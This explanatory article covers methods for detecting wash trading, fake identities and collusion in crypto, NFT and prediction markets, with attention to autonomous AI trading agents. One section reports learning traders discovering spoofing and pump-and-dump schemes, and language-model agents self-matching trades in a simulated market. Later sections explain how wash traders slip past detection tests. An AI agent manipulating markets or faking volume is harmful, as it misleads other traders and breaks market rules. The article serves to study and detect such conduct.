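# Detecting self-dealing and fake activity by autonomous AI agents in markets

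## Wash trades, fake identities and collusion: what the terms mean

Wash trading is buying and selling an asset without taking a real position in it, usually to make the market look busier than it is. A trader can do this from one account, from many accounts under different names, or with other traders. United States law prohibits it, but Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, point to evidence that it is widespread on some exchanges, especially cryptocurrency exchanges that shield their users' identities. Exchanges, regulators and academics have built tests to find it, and several look for trading that seems too regular or too fast for a person. Those tests become less useful once AI agents trade and pay on their own, because honest agents' trading is also regular and fast.

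### Order books and market makers

Most exchanges bring buyers and sellers together through an order book, a running list of offers to trade. A buyer's order (a bid) gives a quantity and the highest price the buyer will pay. A seller's order (an ask) gives a quantity and the lowest price the seller will take. An order that nobody has accepted yet rests in the book. When a new order's price meets that of a resting order, the exchange matches the two and records the trade's time, price and size. Volume is the total quantity traded over some period. Order books generally keep the parties anonymous, according to the *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives in the United States.

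A market maker is a trader who keeps both a bid and an ask in the order book and earns the gap between them, called the spread. If a firm bids 49 cents for a contract and asks 51, and one stranger sells to it while another buys from it, the firm makes two cents and ends with no position. It may do this thousands of times a day. Accounts with huge volume and almost no lasting position are therefore common, and Sirolly and colleagues warn that this makes fast trading with little exposure a poor sign of wash trading. The market maker still takes a risk, because the price can move between the purchase and the sale, and nobody has agreed in advance to buy the contract.

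### Wallets and the agents that hold them

On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, an account is called a wallet. It has a public address and a private key, which the holder uses to authorise payments. Wallets are pseudonymous. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, anyone can look up an address and see its trades, their prices and the addresses on the other side, but not the owner's name. Polymarket did not verify its users' identities during the period that Sirolly and colleagues studied, which ended in October 2025, so one person could open any number of wallets.

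An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out trades or payments without a person approving each one. The crypto exchange Coinbase launched wallets for these agents in February 2026. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes an agent that can spend, earn and trade within limits per session and per transaction, while the private key stays inside Coinbase's infrastructure and never reaches the model.

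Share trading has moved the same way. The US broker Robinhood (2026) opened to customers' own agents in May, giving each agent access only to a dedicated account. In September it began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents. Robinhood's ready-made agents need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer switches that setting off, and they fit the definition above only when it is off. According to the September announcement from Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Those tools include market data, so the number of trades cannot be inferred from that figure.

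Agents also buy data, computing power and access to other software. In a payment over x402, the most widely used protocol for such purchases, the paying agent signs an authorisation, and a separate party called the facilitator relays it to the blockchain and covers the network fee. Each payment completed on the blockchain is called a settlement. The operator behind the payer may control only one wallet. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator may also control many paying wallets and the wallets that receive the money.

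### Definitions

The CFTC glossary defines wash trading as entering into transactions to give the appearance of purchases and sales "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020), a CME Group advisory to users of its futures exchanges, describes a fictitious trade as one made "without the intent to take a bona fide market position". Both definitions involve market risk and intent. Market risk is the chance of a loss because the price moves while a trader holds the asset. A trader who sells to himself at a fixed price takes no such risk. Intent distinguishes an arranged trade from a coincidence, and in the CFTC's definition it is the intent to make it look as if purchases and sales took place.

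CME Group defines a wash trade by two elements, a wash result and the intent to achieve one. A wash result is a purchase and a sale of the same instrument, at the same or a similar price, for accounts with the same beneficial owner. The beneficial owner is the person or firm that gains or loses from an account, even if the account is in another name. Investigators may infer intent from prearrangement, or from orders that the trader should have known would produce a wash result.

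Someone who has only the trade records can see the result of a trade but has to guess its purpose. Detection work therefore needs a wider definition of a wash trade, as a trade or set of trades that creates recorded volume without a real change in anyone's market position. Sirolly and colleagues include the purpose of inflating volume in their definition, but they present their results as estimates of activity consistent with wash trading. They have no ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which trades were fake.

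A self-match is a trade in which one account is both buyer and seller. It is easy to spot if the record names the accounts, and it can happen by accident.

Sybil identities are multiple accounts that one party runs and presents as independent. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. A trader can use such accounts to wash trade without any account trading with itself, or to repeatedly claim a reward meant to be given once per person. Common funding alone does not prove that accounts are Sybils, because companies that manage agents' wallets for many customers ordinarily fund them all from one treasury, as Ling and colleagues note.

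Collusion requires more than one owner. In explicit collusion, rivals agree on what each will do, and they can use the agreement to fake volume. In tacit collusion, they keep prices or profits above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, for instance because each market maker has learned that narrowing its spread only leads the others to narrow theirs. The trades in tacit collusion are normally real, but customers pay too much.

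### An example with three accounts

Suppose three accounts, A, B and C, trade a contract priced at about 50 cents. A holds 100 contracts and the others hold none. A sells its 100 to B at 50 cents, B sells them to C at the same price, and C sells them back to A, again at 50 cents. The exchange records three trades, for a total of 300 contracts and $150. Fees aside, every account ends with the contracts and cash it began with. Viewed alone, each trade is an ordinary transfer of 100 contracts between two accounts.

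What to call this round depends on who owns the accounts and what the owners knew. The table sets it beside some variants.

| What happens | Recorded volume | Net change in contracts (A, B, C) | Which definition it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns all three accounts and plans the round | 300 | 0, 0, 0 | Wash trade; Sybil identities too, if the owner presents the accounts as independent |
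| Three owners agree on the round to qualify for a rebate | 300 | 0, 0, 0 | Wash trade through explicit collusion |
| Three owners with no arrangement trade at 50, 52 and 49 cents as their views change | 300 | 0, 0, 0 | None: ordinary trading |
| A's new sell order for 100 meets A's own resting bid | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | Self-match; a wash trade in the wider sense, and for CME Group only with intent |
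| All three ask 53 cents, without agreement, where competition would bring 51; a customer buys 100 from A | 100 | −100, 0, 0 | Tacit collusion, no wash trade |

The rebate scheme resembles one of CME Group's examples of prohibited trading, in which participants in an incentive programme buy and sell similar quantities opposite each other and finish with no net change in position. This is prohibited even if the participants have different owners and arranged nothing beforehand, provided they had reason to know that the trades faced no market risk or price competition.

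The honest round has the same volume and net positions as the fake ones and differs only in the cash. A is up $1, B is up $2 and C is down $3, because each of them was exposed to the price for a while. This difference is a weak test, since a wash trader can vary the prices a little to imitate it. A fake round also doesn't always close. If an outsider steps in and buys the contracts that B meant for C, the three accounts together have 100 fewer contracts and $50 more, and the exchange has recorded one genuine sale among the fakes. Such interruptions are one reason Sirolly and colleagues consider a search for closed circles insufficient.

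Volume is worth faking because people act on it. Polymarket's home page ranks markets by 24-hour volume by default, and traders take high volume as a sign that they can buy and sell easily. Exchanges and crypto projects also pay for activity directly, through fee rebates, points or airdrops (free distributions of tokens, often in proportion to past activity), so a fake trade can be profitable whenever the reward exceeds its cost.

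### Operator, agent or accident

When an AI agent does the trading, it is harder to say whose intent matters. The simplest case is an operator who tells a group of agents to trade with one another until they qualify for a reward. The agents are tools, and the intent is the operator's, as it would be with an ordinary trading script.

An agent might also fake activity without being told to, because doing so serves a goal it was given. The evidence for this comes mostly from related kinds of manipulation. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes an experiment in ABIDES, a simulated market, in which a trader that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, discovered spoofing (placing orders to move the price rather than to trade). *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites a genetic algorithm, a program that improves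 strategies by selection and variation, which arrived at a pump-and-dump (buying to push a price up, then selling to those who follow) in an artificial market. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, also reports that agents given only a profit goal drift towards manipulation. None of these cases is a wash trade, but they make it plausible that an agent with a volume target would turn to wash trading if that were the easiest way to meet it. Rules built around human intent fit such a case badly.

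There is direct evidence that AI agents can trade with themselves by accident. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a legitimate market-making task in a simulated order book. Once a minute for twelve minutes, the model received the state of the book and a list of its own open orders, and replied with new ones. With no check on its orders and no reminder about conduct, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, each time because a new order crossed one of its own resting quotes. With a one-sentence reminder, it did so in 2 of 30. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions, with and without the reminder.

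Accident is the natural reading, since the task was to quote both sides of the market, not to raise volume. But this remains an interpretation, as Nandi and colleagues state that their alert patterns do not estimate intent. The model could also see its open orders, which matters under a standard of what a trader should have known. CME Group generally tolerates incidental self-matches but may treat more frequent ones from a single algorithm as wash trades.

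All three cases can produce identical trades. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the operator's instructions, the agent's logs, or a chance to rerun the agent under a different instruction. An outsider with only the trade record has none of this material, but the broker has some of it. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood offers to compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did, though it states that it does not monitor or audit the agents that customers bring.

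### What each kind of evidence can observe

Ling and colleagues group the established signs of fake activity on blockchains into six: the same controller or funder on both sides of a transaction; closed loops that leave balances unchanged; repeated circulation of the same capital; identical or round amounts; accounts that start up together and act at machine-regular intervals; and accounts that rarely deal with outsiders. Honest agents also show several of these signs, because they are automated and busy by design, pay a metered service the same $0.001 each time, and may be funded by a shared treasury. Ling and colleagues think the remaining test is whether the money ever reaches someone outside the group.

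How far anyone can pursue that question depends on the data. Anonymous trade records contain times, prices and sizes. A statistician can use them to test whether trading looks natural and estimate how much of the volume is fake, but not to identify the accounts responsible. Records with account numbers or wallet addresses also show who traded with whom and, on a blockchain, who funded whom. They can reveal groups of linked accounts, but not who owns them. Studies of agent payments use the same sort of ledger. Researchers can count every settlement and trace the money, but the request behind each payment was made off the blockchain, so the ledger doesn't show whether anybody wanted what was bought.

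In an experiment, the researcher writes the agent's instructions, sees every order and knows which trades were fake, but the market is usually simulated. The terms of a reward programme are evidence of motive because they show which trades would be profitable, and activity that starts and stops with the reward is suspicious. Regulators and exchanges can get the best evidence of intent because they can demand ownership records and private messages, but their cases cover only the traders they caught.

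## Tests on anonymous trade records

A single fake trade looks like a real one in a record without account names, but thousands of fake trades may be detectable. Honest trading produces regular patterns in trade sizes, which a program that invents trades may fail to reproduce.

Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, applied this idea to about 448 million trades in Bitcoin, Ethereum, Litecoin and XRP, made on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges (Bitstamp, Coinbase and Gemini) held a licence from New York State's financial regulator, and they used trading on these three as the benchmark for honest activity. They split the 26 unlicensed exchanges by web traffic into 10 busier ones (Tier 1) and 16 quieter ones (Tier 2), then ran three tests on the trade sizes.

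### First digits

In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with the digit d as P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The pattern arises when quantities grow by percentages. Such a quantity has to double to get from 1 to 2 but grow only 11% to get from 9 to 10, so it spends far more time with a first digit of 1.

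The usual check is the chi-squared statistic. To compute it, analysts square the difference between the observed and expected counts for each digit, divide by the expected count, and add up the nine results. If the sizes follow Benford's law, the total exceeds 15.5 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose two exchanges each report 100 Bitcoin trades. Exchange X has customers of all kinds. On exchange Y, a script trades with itself in random sizes spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 BTC.

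| First digit | Expected | Exchange X | Exchange Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 27 | 14 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 20 | 9 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 8 | 13 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5 | 11 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 6 | 11 |
| Chi-squared | | 2.7 | 38.0 |

X passes and Y fails, mostly because Y has too few ones and too many eights and nines. If an honest customer of X sets a program to buy 0.05 BTC every hour, and 20 of these purchases enter the record, the statistic for X rises to about 41. X then fails by more than Y, although all of X's trades are real.

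With millions of trades, the ordinary chi-squared test flags even trivial departures from Benford's law, so Cong and colleagues worked with the frequencies of the digits instead of the raw counts. The three licensed exchanges passed for every currency. Two of the ten Tier-1 and eight of the sixteen Tier-2 exchanges failed for at least one currency.

### Round sizes

People tend to order round amounts, such as 0.5 BTC rather than 0.4873 BTC, so their trades cluster at round sizes. Wash-trading programs often choose sizes at random, which dilutes this clustering. Cong and colleagues measured the clustering by comparing the frequency of each round size with that of the most common unrounded size nearby. On Bitstamp, trades of exactly 0.02 BTC made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025 BTC, while the most common unrounded size in that range made up 2.5%.

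All three licensed exchanges showed significant clustering at round trade sizes in every currency they traded. Half of the Tier-2 exchanges showed none in any currency. Results for Tier-1 exchanges were mixed. Bitfinex's, for example, resembled those of the licensed exchanges, while KuCoin showed no significant difference between round and unrounded sizes.

### The largest trades

In most financial markets, the share of trades larger than size x falls roughly as x^(−α) when x is large, a pattern called a power law. The share falls faster when the tail exponent α is higher. If α is 1.5, a typical value for stock markets, trades above 10 BTC are about 2.8 times as common as trades above 20 BTC. One explanation is that the sizes of investment funds also follow a power law, and the biggest funds place the biggest trades.

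Cong and colleagues fitted the exponent to the largest 10% of trades and counted a value between 1 and 2 as normal, because earlier research had found such values for stocks and Bitcoin. The licensed exchanges fell within this range. Half of the Tier-1 exchanges did so for every currency, but only three of the sixteen Tier-2 exchanges did.

The licensed exchanges passed every test, while ten of the Tier-2 exchanges failed more than 65% of theirs. Failing many tests is stronger evidence than failing one, because unusual but honest customers might distort one pattern without affecting the others.

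### Estimating the fake volume

A failed test shows that something is odd about an exchange's trading, but not how much of the volume is fake. For that, Cong and colleagues went back to rounding. They called a Bitcoin trade unrounded if its last non-zero digit was worth less than 0.01 BTC, so 0.25 BTC is round and 0.2537 BTC is not. Honest trading includes both kinds. Using weekly data from the licensed exchanges, they fitted the relation

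ln(unrounded volume) = a + b × ln(round volume) + error.

They then put each unlicensed exchange's round volume into the formula to predict how much unrounded volume honest trading would produce there. They counted any unrounded volume the exchange reported beyond that amount as wash trading.

In a simplified version with a fixed ratio, suppose round trades make up 30% of honest volume, and an exchange reports 1,000 BTC, of which only 100 BTC is in round trades. Those 100 BTC should come with about 233 BTC of honest unrounded trades. The formula therefore estimates that the remaining 667 BTC, or about 67% of the volume, is fake.

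Cong and colleagues estimated that wash trading made up an average of more than 70% of reported volume on the 26 unlicensed exchanges. The average was 53% for Tier 1 exchanges and 82% for Tier 2. After they adjusted for the exchanges' age, rank and web traffic, the overall average fell to about 61%.

Estimating fake volume from rounding assumes that the licensed exchanges have almost no wash trading. As a check, Cong and colleagues used each pair of licensed exchanges to estimate the fake volume on the third, and got less than 5% on average. This shows that the three are similar, but not that all three are free of wash trading. The method also assumes that wash trades are unrounded. If some fake trades were in round sizes, the method would miss them and would also count more of the unrounded trades as honest, so the estimate would be too low.

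Honest market makers and other automated traders also produce unrounded trade sizes. The method's most important assumption is that their trading bears the same relation to round trading on unlicensed exchanges as on licensed ones. If round trades made up 15% of honest volume on the exchange in the example, the same trades would give an estimate of 33% instead of 67%, and at 10% the estimate would be zero.

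In their defence, Cong and colleagues cite evidence that trading programs generally run on any exchange, and point out that traders did not leave Coinbase when it obtained its licence in 2017. They also rely on the first-digit and tail tests, which depend less on rounding. These tests make large-scale faking on the worst exchanges hard to doubt, though the percentages are much less certain.

### The Mt. Gox records

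Checking whether the tests detect wash trading requires running them on trades already known to be fake. Hackers leaked such trades in 2014, when Mt. Gox, for years the world's dominant Bitcoin exchange, collapsed. Its internal records identify the account on each side of every trade. Aloosh and Li (2023), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, found 115,275 trades between June 2011 and May 2013 in which the same account was both buyer and seller, or 2.1% of all trades in that period. They treated these as wash trades and ran the tests separately on them and on all the other trades.

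This is the best ground truth available for an ordinary exchange, but it has errors in both directions. Some self-matches may be accidents, and Aloosh and Li raise the possibility that badly written trading programs traded against their own orders. Anyone who wash traded through two accounts was put in the group labeled honest.

The first-digit test held up. Its chi-squared statistic was 69.7 for the self-trades, a clear failure, and 7.9 for the rest, a pass.

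The test for clustering at round trade sizes distinguished self-trades from other trades only after Aloosh and Li adjusted it. With the original definition of a round size, neither self-trades nor other trades clustered. The price of Bitcoin ranged from about $1 to $400 over the period, and single trades ran from a tiny fraction of a coin to more than 34,000 BTC. A multiple of 0.01 BTC means little to someone buying 300 BTC. Aloosh and Li therefore sorted the trades by size and defined round sizes separately for each size group. The other trades then clustered in every size group, while the self-trades clustered in only one of twelve comparisons.

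The tail test was wrong about both groups of trades. The exponent for the self-trades, estimated by two methods, was 1.88 and 1.58, inside the supposedly normal range of 1 to 2, while the exponent for the other trades was 2.67 and 2.05, outside it. Aloosh and Li concluded that the test may be unreliable. Cong and colleagues replied that wash trades in those early years consisted of many small transactions, and that Bitcoin's volatile price may also have affected the result.

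There may be a simpler explanation. As Aloosh and Li describe them, both methods estimate the exponent of the density, or the relative frequency of trades at a given size. That exponent is one higher than α, which describes the share of trades above a given size, and the range of 1 to 2 applies to α. Subtracting one gives 1.67 and 1.05 for the other trades, which are inside the range, and 0.88 and 0.58 for the self-trades, which are outside it. On this reading, the test worked. Confirming this would require rerunning the test on the Mt. Gox data, and until then the tail test is best treated as unproven.

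Aloosh and Li also checked two tests that other researchers had proposed. One measures how far trading volume, or the number of trades, in ten-minute intervals departs from a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve). The other counts sudden shifts in the level of trading. Both tests separated self-trades from the other trades, although the second did so reliably only on logarithms of the data. Part of the difference may arise because self-trades averaged little more than one per ten minutes, compared with more than fifty for the other trades, and a series that sparse can hardly follow a smooth curve.

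For all these comparisons, Aloosh and Li had already separated the self-trades from the others, but an outside investigator would not have them separated. In a public record, the same trades would be mixed with fifty times as many ordinary ones. Aloosh and Li came closer to real conditions when they tried to identify the ten-minute windows that contained self-trades using only public information. The first-digit statistic and the share of unrounded trades both did better than chance. A simple index based on unusually many trades of unusually small size also beat chance, and did about as well as the more elaborate tests.

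The Mt. Gox study therefore supports two of the three tests as signs of wash trading, but it does not check the calculation behind the 70% figure. The low share of self-trades on Mt. Gox does not contradict that figure, because the exchange had little competition, and so little reason to inflate its volume, and because the count omits trades between two accounts with the same owner.

### Roundness estimates on NFT marketplaces

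The estimate can be checked against sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique digital items such as artworks, because the blockchain records the wallets on both sides of each sale. Hemenway Falk, Tsoukalas and Zhang (2023), in *Can AI Detect Wash Trading?*, used these records to flag suspicious sales on three marketplaces. They flagged a sale if one wallet was both buyer and seller, if two wallets traded items from the same collection back and forth, if a wallet bought the same item three or more times, or if a third wallet had sent money to both parties. They then estimated the fake share from the roundness of the prices alone.

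| Marketplace | Share of value flagged from wallets | Share estimated from roundness |
|---|---|---|
| LooksRare | 95.7% | 76.4% |
| Blur | 58.2% | 12.6% |
| OpenSea | 26.4% | 51.9% |

The averages, 60% and 47%, are fairly close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On a typical marketplace the roundness estimate was off by 30 percentage points, and it ranked OpenSea as far more manipulated than Blur, although the wallet data indicated that Blur was more manipulated. It made these errors even though the test favoured it. Hemenway Falk and colleagues took each marketplace's benchmark from its own unflagged sales, which nobody with only an anonymous record could identify.

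Changing the definition of a round price for each marketplace cut the average gap between the estimate and the flagged share to 14 points. But the researchers chose each definition to minimize that gap, so an investigator would need to know the flagged share in advance. Their machine-learning models came much closer, partly by using each trader's recent activity. That information requires account names, so such models belong with the methods that trace who trades with whom.

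First digits of prices did not distinguish flagged from unflagged sales on these marketplaces. Both groups broke Benford's law on all three. On LooksRare, about 9% of prices in each group started with a 9, twice the expected share, as would happen if sellers liked to price just below a round number. Hemenway Falk and colleagues report larger test statistics for the unflagged sales and interpret this as a greater departure from the law, but their statistic grows with the number of sales, and the unflagged groups were larger. If the test uses percentages instead of counts, as Cong and colleagues' test of exchanges did, both LooksRare groups pass.

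The flags are open to dispute. More than 80% of the flagged sales on each marketplace met the shared-funder condition, but a shared funder does not prove a shared owner, even after Hemenway Falk and colleagues excluded known exchanges and smart contracts (programs on the blockchain). They flagged 31% of OpenSea's sales, whereas *NFT Bubbles* (2023), which also identified wash trades with four filters, found most of them on other marketplaces and expected relatively few on OpenSea. The size of the roundness method's error on OpenSea therefore depends on which study's flags are used to measure it.

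### Trade counts and complexity measures

Recent work goes beyond trade sizes and examines how the number of trades, the volume and the price move together. In an ordinary market, minutes with more trades also have more volume and larger price movements. Trades generated by a program may raise the number of trades without affecting volume or price. *Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures* (Zwydak, Wątorek and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mismatches in Bitcoin, Ethereum and XRP trading on Binance, Bitget, KuCoin and Kraken between April and June 2025.

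The tests reduced each record to one-minute series of price changes, volume and trade counts, and calculated several measures of how these series behave. One measure, the detrended cross-correlation, removes the local trend from two series over short stretches and measures how closely the remaining fluctuations move together, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Another, approximate entropy, measures how often similar short patterns in a series stop being similar one step later, so a high value means that the series is hard to predict from its recent past.

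On 21 May 2025 the number of Bitcoin and Ethereum trades on Bitget jumped, and it stayed high until the end of June. Bitcoin trades occurred in about 12 seconds of an average minute before the jump and in more than 55 afterwards. The average Bitcoin trade shrank from 0.0078 to 0.0024 BTC, and the average Ethereum trade from 0.66 to 0.027 ETH. The correlation between trade count and volume fell close to zero for much of the following weeks, while the entropy of the trade counts rose sharply. Bitget's trade counts had also correlated with those of the other exchanges, at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, but this correlation disappeared.

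Prices on Bitget continued to track those elsewhere, so a price-based check would have missed the change. XRP trading on Bitget showed no such break, so the cause is unlikely to be a general change in how the exchange reports trades. When Zwydak and colleagues removed the smallest trades, minutes without any trading reappeared.

They do not call this wash trading. New trading programs, a different way of splitting orders or a change in how market makers supplied quotes could also explain it, and public data cannot distinguish these causes. The tiny trades would also have been an inefficient way to inflate volume, which rose much less than the number of trades. One advantage over the 2019 design is that this approach can compare an exchange with its own past, so it doesn't need a licensed exchange as a benchmark for honest trading. However, it would miss steady faking that began before the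 data did.

### Honest software

Automated trading was already common in 2019, and Cong and colleagues accounted for it by measuring how much unrounded volume accompanies round trades on licensed exchanges. AI agents make that adjustment less reliable because they can take over the small, ordinary orders that people used to type by hand, which produce much of the rounding.

An honest market could fail all three tests if agents trade in it. An agent told to buy $50 of Bitcoin at a price of $9,137 orders 0.005472 BTC, which is not a round size. A person who enters the amount in dollars produces the same number, but an agent may also calculate the dollar amount, for instance as 2% of a portfolio, so neither figure is round. If thousands of agents share a default order size, many of their trade sizes start with the same digit, as the hourly purchases did on exchange X. Spending limits on each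 transaction, which Coinbase builds into its wallets for agents, can remove the large trades that form the tail. Agents' payments often repeat one fixed price, so they fit the patterns even less well.

The signs on Bitget are just as ambiguous. If a broker launched an agent service and the agents made small purchases around the clock, the record might show a sudden rise in tiny trades with little connection to volume or price.

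Investigators could recalculate the benchmark using licensed exchanges where agents already trade. This would help only if agents made up a similar share of honest trading on the suspected exchange. In the earlier example, a different mix moved the estimate from 67% to zero. Wash traders can also adapt, since anyone who knows the tests can write a script that passes them.

No one knows how often the tests would wrongly flag honest software. Aloosh and Li could separate self-trades from other trades, and Hemenway Falk and colleagues could separate flagged sales from unflagged ones. But neither study separated honest people from honest programs, which is necessary to calculate a false-positive rate for the programs.

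## Tests that trace who trades with whom

Exchanges that settle trades on a blockchain publish the addresses on both sides of every trade. On two early ones, IDEX and EtherDelta, trade sizes looked natural, with large trades rarer than small ones and sizes clustered at round amounts such as 5 ether. Tests that didn't use the addresses would have found little. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, used the addresses and found wash trades worth $159 million.

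### Trades that go round in a circle

Victor and Weintraud looked for sets of trades that leave every participant's position unchanged, as in the CFTC's definition. Checking every possible set is impractical, since just 30 trades form more than a billion sets, so they began by finding accounts that repeatedly trade in circles.

For each token, Victor and Weintraud drew a network with an arrow from each seller to each of its buyers, labeled with the number of sales. Accounts that pass a token around among themselves form a strongly connected component, a group in which you can follow the arrows from any account to any other. Honest traders can form one by chance, so Victor and Weintraud counted how often each group recurred. They listed all the connected groups, subtracted one from every label, erased the arrows that reached zero, and listed the groups again, repeating this until no arrows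 remained. If A sold to B 150 times, B to C 150 times and C to A 120 times, the group of three appears in the first 120 lists. They treated groups that appeared in at least 100 lists as suspects.

For each suspect group, the researchers took the trades its members made with one another in one token within an hour and calculated how much each account's holding had changed. If no holding had changed by more than 1% of the average trade, they flagged all the trades in the set. Otherwise, they dropped the latest trade and checked again, stopping if only one trade was left. They then repeated the search on the unflagged trades over periods of days and weeks.

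This flagged 4.0% of trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta between 2017 and 2020. Most of the flagged trades on EtherDelta were self-matches, which an exchange can easily block. On IDEX, flagged trades commonly involved pairs of accounts and rarely involved larger groups. Flagged trades were spread very unevenly across tokens. Almost 10% of the tokens on EtherDelta had practically no other trading.

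The figures are a lower bound because the limits are strict. With a limit of 10 appearances instead of 100, the search would find more, but it might also catch honest short-term traders who happen to meet the same partner again. Such repeat meetings were rare at the time. The median account made one trade per trading partner, and an account at the 99th percentile made 3.25.

### How one outside trade hides the rest

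A single trade with an outsider can defeat this search. Suppose accounts A, B and C from the earlier example again pass 100 contracts round a circle, but A starts with 200. At the start of an hour, A sells 100 to B, but an outsider buys them from B before C can. Counting only trades within the group, A is now down 100 contracts and B is up 100. The three accounts then complete ten rounds with A's remaining 100. After each of those 30 trades, at least one account's total is still off by at least 100. Because the search only drops trades from the end, it never reaches a balanced set and flags nothing in that hour.

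Sirolly and colleagues describe such an interruption on Polymarket. Two wallets, MAY175 and MAY176, passed the same 7,291 contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour. Then a stranger's order took one of the trades and left both wallets holding contracts. Other wash traders never intended their trades to form a circle. One group bought 95 contracts from the market, passed them along a chain of 985 trades among 16 wallets, and sold them back to the market a day later. Many groups also use a wallet for one circle and then replace it, so no set of wallets recurs often enough to look suspicious.

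### Scoring wallets by their counterparties

Sirolly and colleagues dropped the requirement that trades form a circle. Wash traders usually close their positions quickly to free the money for the next fake trade. Many honest traders do this too, but they can't choose whom they trade with on an order book, so they trade with a wide mix of wallets. Wash traders trade mostly with other wallets that keep closing their positions.

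The calculation gives each wallet i an initial score:

x_i(0) = Σ_m s_im × 1{Q_im > 0}

Here s_im is the share of the wallet's volume that it traded in market m, and Q_im is the number of times it closed a position there. The last term is 1 if the wallet closed a position in that market at least once and 0 otherwise. The initial score is therefore the share of a wallet's volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed when it has fallen to 0.5% or less of its peak, so a wash trader can't lower its score by keeping a handful of contracts.

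The score then changes in rounds. In round k,

x_i(k) = ½ × [x_i(0) + Σ_j b_ij × x_j(k−1)]

where b_ij is the share of wallet i's volume, across all markets, in which wallet j was on the other side. Half of the new score comes from the wallet's own habits and half from the average score of its counterparties. The rounds always converge on a single set of final scores, because the remaining error at least halves each time. On Polymarket, 12 rounds were enough.

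The last step is to choose a threshold. A trade counts as a likely wash trade if both wallets score at or above it. The simple version uses one threshold everywhere, such as 0.9. The preferred version picks one for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, so that the wallets above it trade as little as possible with everyone else. It measures this by the spillover:

spillover = 1 − (volume between two high-scoring wallets) ÷ (volume involving at least one of them)

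If no threshold in the range brings the spillover down to 10% or less, the method flags nothing in that market.

### An example with four wallets

Suppose a market has four wallets. A and B belong to one wash trader, M is an honest market maker, and H is an ordinary customer. A and B trade 950 contracts with each other. M buys 50 from each of them by filling orders they intended for each other. H buys 500 contracts from M, sells 400 back and keeps the rest.

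A, B and M each close a position at least once, so they start with a score of 1. H never does and starts at 0. The market maker thus begins with the same score as the wash trader. M does 5% of its volume with A, 5% with B and 90% with H, so its score after one round is

½ × [1 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.90 × 0] = 0.55.

A does 95% of its volume with B and 5% with M, so its score stays at ½ × [1 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1] = 1. H trades only with M, so its score rises to ½ × [0 + 1 × 1] = 0.5.

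| Round | A and B | M (market maker) | H (customer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.775 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.673 | 0.388 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.709 | 0.354 |

M ends well below the threshold range because its main customer doesn't close positions. A and B stay near 1 despite the interruptions. They traded 1,050 contracts, 100 of them with M, so the spillover is 9.5%. That is just low enough for the method to flag the 950 contracts they traded with each other, or 49% of the market's volume.

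If A and B had traded a little more with outsiders, say 940 contracts with each other and 60 each with M, the spillover would be 11.3%, and the market-by-market version would flag nothing. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would still flag them.

### Results for Polymarket

Sirolly and colleagues applied this method to every order-book trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, a total of 29.0 billion contracts worth $15.5 billion. It flagged 24% of the contracts traded. For 14% of the 1.26 million wallets, more than half of the wallet's volume was suspect.

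The flagged share began to climb in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December. It fell below 5% by May 2025, then returned to about 20% in early October. Polymarket charged no trading fees in this period, and many users hoped for an airdrop.

Sports markets had the highest flagged share, at 45% of all-time volume, followed by election markets at 17%, other politics at 12% and crypto at 3%. In single weeks the share reached 95% for elections and 90% for sports. Yet fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades. In most of the 50 largest markets, the flagged share was either above 90% or below 10%.

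These percentages count contracts, not dollars, and the difference is large when a contract costs a fraction of a cent. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election was the fifth largest on the platform, with 326.5 million contracts traded. The method flagged 98.5% of them, but the trading was worth only $2.6 million in total. Someone who wants to look busy without tying up money will choose such contracts, so 24% of contracts does not mean that 24% of the money was fake.

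The estimate also changes with the threshold, from 18% at a fixed threshold of 0.99 to 29% at 0.9. Sirolly and colleagues chose some settings, including the 10% cap on spillover, by checking that the method caught groups that looked plainly odd in drawings of the trading network. This is a sensible way to tune a method without ground truth, but it makes the exact figure depend partly on judgement.

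### Checks against money transfers

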